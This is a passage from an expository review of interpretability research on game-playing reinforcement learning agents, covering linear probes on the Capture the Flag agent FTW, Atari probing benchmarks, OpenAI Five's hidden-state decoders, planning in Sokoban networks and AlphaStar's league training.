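This comparison doesn't include an untrained network, so some of the improvement might come from random mixing of the inputs. The team also randomly split individual moments between fitting and testing, instead of holding back whole matches. Moments 30 milliseconds apart could therefore end up in both sets, which probably raises all the scores and helps the flexible probe most.

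### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) contains the most detailed probing study of a strong video game agent. The agent plays a version of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena in which two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores by taking the opponents' flag and carrying it to their own flag, which must be at its base at that moment. Players can "tag" an opponent to send them back to their base, and a tagged carrier drops the flag where they stand. The team with the higher score after five minutes wins. The map is different in every match, so an agent can't memorise a route.

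The agent, called FTW ("For the Win"), receives an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own point of view 15 times a second. Its hidden state comes from two recurrent networks, one that updates at every step and one that updates every several steps. DeepMind trained 30 such agents over about 450,000 matches with and against each other. Each agent also learned how much reward to give itself for events such as picking up a flag.

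Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in a tournament with the agents as teammates and opponents. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than a pair of people. A person beat two agents only when paired with an agent, and then with a probability of 5%. Two professional games testers did better, winning consistently on one fixed map after six hours by charting the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. On random maps they won only 25% of matches, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents did not face the world's best players, so FTW is not superhuman in the strict sense.

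Some of FTW's advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. It tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of its attempts hit, compared with 48% of theirs. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported in *Capture the Flag* that strong human players still won only 21% of their matches against new agents that received every image 267 milliseconds late.

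To find out what FTW encodes, the team wrote 40 yes/no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later (about 1.3 seconds either way), which gives 200 facts. They fitted linear probes to 4.5 million moments, tested them on whole held-out matches, and compared FTW with an untrained copy and with a weaker agent trained by self-play. Facts about the past were especially easy to decode. Probes for whether both flags were lying away from their bases had an AUC of 91% for FTW and 70% for the self-play agent.

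Facts about the agent's own base became readable from its internal state first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate's situation came later.

Single neurons encoded some facts about the game. For each of several situations, researchers looked for the neuron whose activity best indicated, using a simple threshold, whether the agent was in that situation. They counted a neuron as selective if the threshold was right more than 97% of the time over 100 matches. FTW had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. One of FTW's was active if and only if its teammate was holding the flag. This fact could be read from the network after 45,000 matches, well before FTW passed the average human player at roughly 100,000, but only from many neurons together. The single neuron appeared at around 200,000 matches, after FTW had passed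 strong human players at roughly 180,000.

The 97% threshold is easy to meet for rare situations. If a situation occurs in 2% of moments, a neuron that never responds is right 98% of the time. The team's plots are better evidence, since they show a clear separation between each neuron's activity during the situation and its activity at other times.

The game displays the status of the flags on the screen, so part of the agent's apparent knowledge about flags might be a copy of this display. The team did not fit the same probes to the raw pixels to check. A saliency map for one neuron, which encodes whether an opponent holds the agent's flag, is some evidence against this. In the one situation shown, the neuron was sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag, then to both opponents, and then to the display once the flag had been returned. It seems to combine several signs of whether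 an opponent holds the flag.

### Which Atari variables can be read

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, created a benchmark for probes in 22 games. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of memory, in which the game stores positions, scores and clocks. The team used annotated source code to identify what the bytes mean and labelled 308 variables, from the position of the ball in Pong to each brick in Breakout. For each variable, a linear probe must predict the exact value out of 256 possibilities. The probe is graded by its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.

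The benchmark was mainly meant to compare ways of training a network to describe images without rewards. The best method, ST-DIM, trains the network to tell whether two patches or screens come from consecutive moments. The table, which uses screens from random play, compares ST-DIM with an untrained network of the same design and with one trained directly on the right answers.

| Kind of variable | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Trained on the answers |
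|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects, such as balls and missiles | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of enemies and other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Other, such as the room number | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Displays were the easiest to read from the network's internal state. Small objects were the hardest, although a ball or missile often decides the game. A network can also do well in training by relying on one easy variable. In Boxing, a competing method encoded the clock well (0.79) but barely encoded the player's vertical position (0.04), because the clock alone can distinguish most screens.

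None of these networks had learned to play, but in an appendix Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO for 50 million frames. Surprisingly, the probes scored an average of 0.27 on the trained agents, compared with 0.38 on an untrained network, and they scored lower on the trained agents in 20 of the 22 games. In Pong, the PPO agent that supplied the screens averaged 21 points, the maximum, yet the probes scored 0.09 on the trained features and 0.10 on the untrained ones.

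An agent that plays perfect Pong must have some information about where the ball is. But it may only need the ball's position relative to its paddle, and this probe tests for the absolute position. The probe also counts an error of one pixel the same as an error of fifty. Training may therefore have discarded details that random weights preserve. Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary, but it is a good reason not to conclude from a low probe score that an agent lacks the information, or from a moderate score that it learned the information in training.

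A more recent study, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), had more success decoding the ball's position. It probed two world models, which are networks that learn to predict a game's next screens so that an agent can practise inside the prediction. In Breakout, a linear probe on a model called IRIS reached an R² of 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and over 0.99 for the paddle and the score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same kind of probe on raw pixels reached −1.31 for the ball but also over 0.99 for the paddle and the score, so only the ball result is evidence of something the model learned. The study probed models of the game, and an agent that trains inside one may encode less than the model does.

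### Is a readable fact knowledge?

Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has knowledge of a fact if a linear probe can read it accurately from the agent's internal state. One argument for this definition is that nobody trained FTW to report who had the flag, so if a linear probe can read this from its internal state, FTW probably came to encode it by learning to win. Another is that the layers that choose the action, like the probe, start with weighted sums of the numbers in that state, so they can easily use whatever the probe can read. Liu and colleagues make this second point about their football agents. They also found that the stronger a football agent was, the more accurately a probe could predict the next events of a match from its hidden state.

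Probe scores can overstate what an agent has learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, a probe scored 0.68 on an untrained network, whose random weights contain no knowledge of the game. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the fact it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with a network whose internal activity did not contain the probed concept. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, the probe scored about 50%, as expected by chance. As the two became more correlated in the data, the probe's accuracy rose, although the concept was still absent. In Capture the Flag, a probe for "an opponent has my flag" might similarly be detecting that the agent is chasing someone.

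An agent's internal state may encode a fact that plays no part in its decisions. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the original network a main limitation of probing. Some experiments it covers found that networks use the features that probes identify, while others found that they sometimes don't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses.

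The objections are convincing against the claim that a probe reveals "knowledge", if knowing a fact includes using it. But with good controls, a probe can still establish that a network computes and keeps a fact that was not easy to read from its inputs, such as which player is closest to the ball. It is accurate to say that the network "encodes" such a fact.

### Testing whether the agent uses the fact

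The simplest intervention is to change the agent's input. Liu and colleagues moved one object on the football pitch, left everything else as it was, and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to less than 5 for the teammate and about 10 for an opponent. The agents had come to use the positions of other players. This test doesn't show which internal numbers carry that information, or whether they are the ones the probes read.

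To test that, a researcher has to change the hidden state itself. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state along it should make the network treat the fact as more or less true:

z′ = z + α × (w / length of w)

Here α sets the size of the push. *When Does Reward Teach State?* checks whether the agent's preferred action then changes in the way the fact predicts, and compares the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction. Zhang also pushed IRIS along its probe directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. He took this as confirmation that the model uses these facts, but a larger push in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions more. He did not report results for a random direction or measure whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

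*Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction does not test whether the network needs a fact. The network may hold the same information in other directions. If the agent plays as before after the deletion, the researcher has to fit a new probe to check whether the fact is gone.

FTW's teammate neuron would suit such an experiment. A capture counts only while the team's own flag is at its base, so an agent whose teammate is carrying the opponents' flag has a reason to protect its own. If the neuron influences the agent's behavior, activating it when the teammate isn't carrying the flag should make the agent return to its base to defend. Jaderberg and colleagues did not try this. Other researchers have run such experiments on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the encoded facts concern the agent's own future moves.

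## Whether the agents plan ahead: Dota 2 and Sokoban

Some game programs are designed to plan. MuZero, which plays Atari games, learns a model of the game and uses it to try out sequences of moves before making one. OpenAI Five has no such planner. Its network turns the latest observation and its hidden state directly into an action, 7.5 times a second. Yet its heroes would gather, cross the map together and attack one defensive tower after another, as if pursuing a goal minutes away.

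OpenAI's training method makes this more puzzling. The learning algorithm received games in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. When it adjusted the network, it followed errors back through only 16 steps of the hidden state's history, or about 2 seconds of a 45-minute game.

Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. "Model-free" in their title means nobody gave the agent a separate model of the game to search through.

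### How short slices can teach long-term play

The value function estimates the agent's future reward. At the end of each 34-second slice, training uses this estimate in place of the rewards from the rest of the game. If destroying a tower often leads to a win, the estimate rises first for moments just after a tower falls, then for moments just before, and over many games for earlier and earlier moments.

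How far this reaches depends on the discount factor γ. Berner and colleagues define the agent's horizon as the duration of one step divided by 1 − γ. OpenAI Five's final γ was 1 − 1/6300, which gives a horizon of 14 minutes. They also took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate against the original rose with every extension up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank.

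OpenAI Five therefore learned to act in ways that help it minutes later, but good habits can have the same effect without any planning. A hero that always collects gold early will be strong in a fight ten minutes later, even if nothing in its network represents that fight. Berner and colleagues themselves say that a hero attacking a tower may have planned the attack, or may just be dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

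### How the hidden state decoders work

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) reasoned that if the agent follows a plan over a long stretch of play, its hidden state is one of the few places it could store that plan. They therefore trained "hidden state decoders", flexible probes that predict future events. At each step of a training game, a decoder takes the hidden state of one hero's network and outputs a number for each event of interest, such as "this hero will help to destroy the enemy's middle tower". Like other probes, it learns from labels, but its labels depend on what happens later in the game.

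For most predictions, this training changes only the decoder. The one exception Berner and colleagues mention is the prediction of who will win. Training it also adjusted the main network slightly, so OpenAI partly trained the agent to encode this information.

The label for an event, or "milestone", is 1 just before the event happens and shrinks for each step further back. If *x(t)* is 1 when the event occurs on the next step and 0 otherwise, the label is

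y(t) = max( γ × y(t+1), x(t) )

Here γ is a discount factor used only for the decoder. Raiman and colleagues set it to 1 − 1/900, or about 0.9989. An event *T* steps away has a label of about γ^T.

| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |

Future rewards, such as the reward for kills, have a slightly different label because they add up:

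y(t) = γ × y(t+1) + x(t)

Suppose a hero will make two kills, 30 and 60 seconds from now, each worth a reward of 1. The reward label is 0.78 + 0.61 = 1.39. A milestone label for "makes a kill" would be 0.78, because it takes only the larger value, which comes from the nearer kill.

Events more than 34 seconds away lie outside the slice, and the training system doesn't wait for the game to finish, so it uses the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice in place of the missing outcome. Suppose a tower will fall in 450 steps and the slice ends in 256. At the end of the slice the tower is 194 steps from falling, so a well-trained decoder outputs γ^194, or 0.81. Discounting this by another 256 steps gives 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.61, the correct label for an event 60 seconds away. An untrained decoder's prediction at the end of the slice is useless. The decoder first learns from slices in which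 a tower falls, and its better predictions then improve the labels in the slices before. The value function learns about distant rewards in the same way.

The output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will come. A value of 0.47 could mean that an attack is certain to come in 90 seconds or that there is a 61% chance of one in 30 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these outputs as probabilities. The prediction of the winner is not discounted over time, so it can be read as a probability.

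### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using hidden states from different points in training. They counted an output as a "yes" if it exceeded a threshold they had chosen on 4,000 other games. Predictions of the agent's own team destroying buildings reached their best F1 score and recall (the share of real events that the decoder catches) about 10,000 versions into training. Predictions of the enemy team's successes kept improving until the end, at 56,000 versions. Decoders for later versions also made their first correct prediction of an event further in advance. The researchers conclude that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, though they write "minutes" in the abstract.

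They then ran the decoders on the two games against OG, the world champions. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, when the agents were about to make that attack, the decoders were also predicting attacks on towers inside OG's base. The agents attacked those towers 29 seconds after that. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map and then on one at the edge of OG's base. When an OG hero came to defend the second tower, the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

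Berner and colleagues describe two more cases from the first game. In the first, two heroes attacked a tower, and the prediction that they would help destroy it rose. The prediction fell to zero when OG's heroes chased them away, although computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later. In the second, all five heroes attacked a tower, but most of them left to chase OG's defenders just before it was destroyed, and the predictions for those heroes dropped. The decoders evidently tracked each hero's own part in an attack as well as whether the tower would be destroyed.

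OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning the first game fell about five minutes in, when OG killed three of its heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes and gathered in the middle of the map, and its estimate reached 95%. Researchers replayed the game through successive versions of Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch and that beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Version 5,000 could already distinguish promising situations from bad ones, and later versions' estimates closely matched OpenAI Five's.

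OpenAI also used this estimate in the only part of the system that planned explicitly, a program for choosing heroes before the match. The program looked up the predicted chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams and made the choice that gave the agent the best chance if the opponents replied as well as possible. After OG's first choice, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. This search ran outside the network and stopped when play began.

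In their other experiment, Raiman and colleagues studied embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent each hero, item and action. They measured the cosine similarity of pairs of embeddings, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average over all pairs stayed near 0.03 throughout training. The average for pairs of actions that players know to be similar rose clearly within 5,000 training steps and levelled off after around 30,000. The network evidently learned which actions serve similar purposes. This knowledge would help an agent plan, but it would also help an agent that only reacts to the present.

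### Whether a forecast is a plan

The decoders may have succeeded because the hidden state contains an intention to attack, which later causes the attack. Or the hidden state may contain a good summary of the present, such as five healthy heroes walking towards a weakly defended tower, from which the decoder can predict what usually happens next. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares agents with and without built-in planners. Access to the explicit plans of MuZero and a similar agent made their next five actions much easier to predict. For agents without an explicit planner, the same ambiguity remained, because their hidden states could have held either plans or only a more convenient description of the situation.

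Some of the events that Raiman and colleagues decoded cannot be the agent's plans, because the agent tries to prevent them. These include the enemy's destruction of the agent's buildings and a hero's death. In one scene from the OG games, the predicted chance of death rose sharply as enemies closed in on a hero, then fell as the hero narrowly escaped. If the same method can predict a death that the agent is trying to avoid, then predicting an attack doesn't show that the agent intends it.

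The timing of the improvements also fits poorly with the planning interpretation. Predictions of the team's own successes stopped improving after about 10,000 versions, but Rerun kept getting much stronger long afterward. Either its planning stopped improving early or these scores measure planning poorly. Stronger opponents may also have made attacks harder to predict.

Raiman and colleagues did not fit decoders to the raw observations for comparison, although the positions of the visible units may be enough to predict many attacks. They also did not alter the hidden state to see whether behaviour changed. If they had altered it so that the decoders predicted an attack on the top tower instead of the middle one, and the heroes had then gone to the top, that would have been strong evidence of a plan.

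The study provides good evidence that OpenAI Five's hidden state contains information about events up to 90 seconds in the future. It does not show that the agent compares possible courses of action or that the decoded information guides its actions, so two of the three conditions for planning remain untested.

### Reading a plan square by square in Sokoban

Researchers have tested all three conditions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small walled board. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The Sokoban studies do not compare their agents with people, but testing these conditions does not require a superhuman agent.

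The agents use a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which runs its three layers three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

A DRC's behaviour had already suggested that it might plan. It solves more levels if experimenters make it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives it time to compute. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level to gain this time, and that training encourages this. They could also predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its hidden state.

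Bush and colleagues looked for the plan as two facts about each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They fitted linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different levels. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for that square. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the four directions, using the layer where each fact was among the easiest to read.

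| Fact about a square | Hidden state, that square | Raw board, that square | Hidden state, 3 × 3 squares | Raw board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the agent's next step onto it | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 | 0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Direction of the next push of a box off it | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

A single square of the raw board contains almost no information about where a box will go, so the second column is an easy baseline to beat. Comparing the first and third columns is more informative. The probes on the hidden state improved only a little when they were also given the neighbouring squares, so the network gathers most of the relevant information at the square itself.

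The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The network seems to store its plan as this kind of map. Bush and colleagues also tested whether it stores a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for these moves had 64 times as many adjustable numbers but did only slightly better than the same probes given the raw board.

The researchers could also watch the map develop. Arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. In some levels, the map first showed a short route that would have trapped a box, then a longer one that worked. The network found another route when the team added a wall across the planned one, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes did not switch to it.

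These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the researchers selected the examples and call the evidence qualitative. For a quantitative test, they built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To solve at least half with 10 squares, it needed two extra steps of standing still, and with 14 it needed three. This is what one would expect if the network searches back from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

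### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on the map, Bush and colleagues edited it by adding the probes' weights to the hidden state. Adding the weights for "never" at a square should mark it as one the agent won't use, and adding those for "left" should put a left arrow there.

They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one that also works. They put "never" on the short route and one arrow at the start of the long route, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the agent itself had two routes, and in another 200 a box did. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

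| Longer route for | Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights made the agent take the longer route in about 30% of its levels, so part of the effect comes from disturbing those squares. The probes' weights did so far more often, and the maps decoded afterwards showed the new route.

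In another experiment, the team tried to improve the agent's play. They took 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time, and added an arrow pointing into the corridor or one that moved the first box out of the way. The agent then solved levels it had always failed. Damage to the network is unlikely to explain this improvement, though it could explain an agent taking a worse route. The effect depended on the layer, and in the second layer the arrow for the box worked no better than random weights.

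### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced how the plan arises. They studied a DRC trained for two billion steps. Its three layers have 96 channels in all, each with one number for every square of the board. They inspected each channel by hand and found that probes were unnecessary. In some channels, for example, a high value on a square means "a box here will go right". They identified 59 such "path channels" for the movements of boxes, the agent or both.

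To check these labels, they erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recalculate it from the current screen. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the number by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry most of the memory the agent needs for difficult levels.

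Because the plan is visible in individual channels, the team could read the connections between them. These are small grids of weights, called kernels, which the network applies in the same way at every square. They build a route as follows:

1. **Start.** Kernels that detect boxes and targets switch on the path channels in the squares around them.
2. **Extend.** Other kernels copy this activity to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
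3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which prevent the route from passing through them.
4. **Backtrack.** The same extending kernels carry negative values back along a route that has hit a wall, which erases its last squares and lets another route grow.
5. **Choose.** Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until the strongest remains.

To test the later steps, the researchers found moments when part of a route faded next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for channels that store nearer moves. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the suppressing connections left both routes active.

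The agent normally chooses the shortest route for a box, and its training reward included a small penalty for every step. But nothing in the path channels seems to measure a route's length. A short route may win only because its two ends meet sooner. If so, the agent could be led to choose a longer one. To test this, the team started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. The way it selects routes therefore differs slightly from what its training rewarded, although the two almost always lead to the same choice.

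The researchers also extended the agent's abilities by adjusting its weights by hand. On boards much larger than those in training, the activity faded before a route was complete. In a zigzag level, the network failed on boards larger than 15 × 15, but multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve the level on boards up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic.

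Four other networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving it by a single square sometimes changes the plan.

They also changed the network's activity at 10,000 moments to try to make the agent take a different action. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, but changing the hidden state with a probe for the same movement worked only 20.7% of the time. For box movements, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes had predicted the agent's moves well even though they gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The decoders for OpenAI Five could also have given weight to such channels.

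### What the small puzzle made possible

In Sokoban, the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would look like, because every move affects only neighbouring squares and arrows on the squares can describe nearly all of a plan. The network's layout also helped, because each square has its own place in the hidden state. A plan in Dota 2 might involve five heroes, the items they will own and an opponent whose position is unknown. OpenAI Five's hidden state has no such layout, and no one knows which of its numbers to inspect.

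Interventions are easier in Sokoban too. A level has no opponent and no chance events, so if the agent takes a different route after a change to its hidden state, the change must be the cause. The researchers could also draw hundreds of levels with exactly two routes. In Dota 2, an experimenter would have to steer five separate hidden states and, because the agent picks its actions partly at random, replay the same situation many times. The decoders of Raiman and colleagues also have several layers, so unlike a linear probe, they don't provide a single direction in which to push the hidden state.

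The same features limit how far the Sokoban result generalizes, because a network laid out like the board is unusually well suited to representing routes on it. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar planning in a Sokoban network without a recurrent hidden state, and early results for a simplified Pac-Man also suggest planning. But both games are played on a grid, by networks that keep the grid's layout. The Sokoban studies show that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in planner, which makes planning in OpenAI Five more plausible but does not show that OpenAI Five plans.

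## StarCraft II: which strategies the agent found

The main studies of AlphaStar examine its training and recorded games, not its internal activity, so they can show which strategies it plays but not how its network represents them.

A strategy means a plan for a whole game: what to build and in what order, when to gather more resources, and when and where to attack. Control means carrying out the plan, for example by pulling each damaged unit out of a fight just before it dies. The two are hard to separate because better control changes which plans are good. An army of fragile units may be an excellent choice for a program that can steer every unit separately, even if it would be a poor one for a person.

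A strategy is a new discovery if it is rare in human play, wins, and doesn't depend on speed or accuracy that people lack. AlphaStar's Grandmaster ranking shows that its play as a whole wins. It is much less clear whether its strategies were rare or whether people could carry them out.

### What AlphaStar took from human games

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe first training AlphaStar to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games (replays) by the top 22% of players. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players near the top of the rankings. The resulting agent, AlphaStar Supervised, ranked above 84% of players without any reinforcement learning.

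The agent's training used human games because random exploration almost never finds a complete strategy in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first use aircraft badly and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worthwhile, it would have to build them and, by chance, use them well over thousands of steps.

Human games also guided the reinforcement learning that followed. The researchers extracted a summary called *z* from each replay. It contains the build order (the first 20 units and buildings the player made) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any point in the game. In training, AlphaStar's main agents received a *z* from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it.

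The reward for the build order depends on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. For example, if the human player builds a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Nexus, and the agent builds only a Pylon, a Gateway and a Nexus, the distance is 1 because the agent has left out one step. The reward for the second part depends on the number of entries on which the two lists differ. If the human game has Stalkers and Phoenixes and the agent's has Stalkers and Oracles, the lists differ on Phoenixes and Oracles, so the number is 2. Each reward was switched on with a probability of 25%. The agents were also penalized throughout training whenever their action probabilities moved away from those of AlphaStar Supervised. AlphaStar received no *z* in its public games and chose its own opening.

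To measure what the human data contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations on a simplified version of the training, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. They rated each version by its results against a fixed set of test agents. On their scale, an agent rated *r*₁ beats one rated *r*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400))

The last column below applies this formula to the published ratings.

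| Use of human data | Rating | Implied chance of beating the full version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 3% |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 | 21% |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 | 41% |
| The same, with *z* as well (full version) | 1,540 | 50% |

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" computer opponent, which was rated 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the rating of the network trained to imitate human players when there was no penalty for departing from human play. Adding that penalty raised the rating by another 380 points. The human games therefore gave AlphaStar a starting point and also helped it improve during reinforcement learning.

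These ablation runs lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the main agents' training for the final version. An agent without human data might do better with much more training, but these runs didn't test that.

Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, objects that the *z* reward and the penalty both encourage AlphaStar to imitate people instead of exploring new tactics. Both do push it toward human play, but the ablations suggest that AlphaStar would have found fewer good strategies without that pressure. The objection still affects how to interpret AlphaStar's games, because the agent copied nearly a million human games and was rewarded for following their openings, so a strategy that looks unusual may well come from one of them.

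### The league

Self-play has a particular weakness in StarCraft. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an agent that trains only against its latest self can go round this circle for ever, forgetting at each step how to beat the strategy before last. The league, Vinyals and colleagues' answer to this problem, trained 12 agents at once and regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents. After 44 days it had almost 900 players, of three kinds:

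- **Main agents**, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They became the final AlphaStar.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

A main agent played 35% of its games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past players of all kinds. The rest were mostly against past main exploiters and old main agents that it could no longer beat. It met difficult past opponents more often, because the chance of drawing an opponent was proportional to

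(1 − chance of beating that opponent)^p

where *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With *p* = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The agent would play 7%, 36% and 57% of these games against them.

An exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player. A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out. It then went back to the AlphaStar Supervised network and started again, so each new search for weaknesses began from human play.

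In the simplified setting, main agents alone had a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Another ablation compared ways of choosing opponents when there were no exploiters. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the mixture of self-play and past opponents, but the agent forgot more. Its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

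The researchers also tested whether the main agents could handle strategies they had not trained against. They trained 17 separate opponents to follow hand-picked values of *z*, such as an early attack with defensive cannons or an early switch to flying units. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a steadily larger share of these opponents.

### Which strategies appeared

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement of an earlier AlphaStar gives the most specific account of how strategies changed during training. The first agents in the training league favoured risky early attacks with Photon Cannons or the invisible Dark Templar. Later agents learned to beat these attacks and replaced them with other strategies, such as building more workers than a base normally has, or sacrificing two Oracles, a kind of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

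For the final version, Vinyals and colleagues charted the units that the Protoss agent built in self-play before and after reinforcement learning. AlphaStar Supervised could build every unit in the game, and its choices varied between games. They also tracked the average numbers of 17 kinds of Protoss unit over the league's 44 days, and found that the mixture changed during training. Exploiters switched rapidly between combinations of units, while the main agents did not. The researchers take the changes as a sign of "diverse strategic progression".

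The changes show that reinforcement learning altered what AlphaStar builds, so the final agent did more than execute the openings it learned from humans better. Its armies may still have been familiar to human players. In self-play, an agent chooses its units to beat a copy of itself, so it might build something else against a human opponent.

Professional players had mixed impressions of how novel the agent's play was. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who advised the project, told DeepMind that the October agent's strategies and style were "entirely its own". Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, after losing to the earlier version, was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". They had seen different agents, and neither counted how often people use the same strategies.

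The training data would allow such a count. The edit distance used to reward AlphaStar for following a human build order could also measure how far each of its own openings is from the nearest human one. An opening that wins often but has no close match among the 971,000 human games could reasonably be called rare. DeepMind published AlphaStar's Battle.net games, which makes the comparison possible, but Vinyals and colleagues did not report one. Openings are only part of a strategy, however. The Oracle sacrifice, for example, might not show up in the first 20 things built.

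### Cycles among 900 agents

Vinyals and colleagues searched the win rates between every pair of the league's roughly 900 players for trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million such cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 made up only of main agents.

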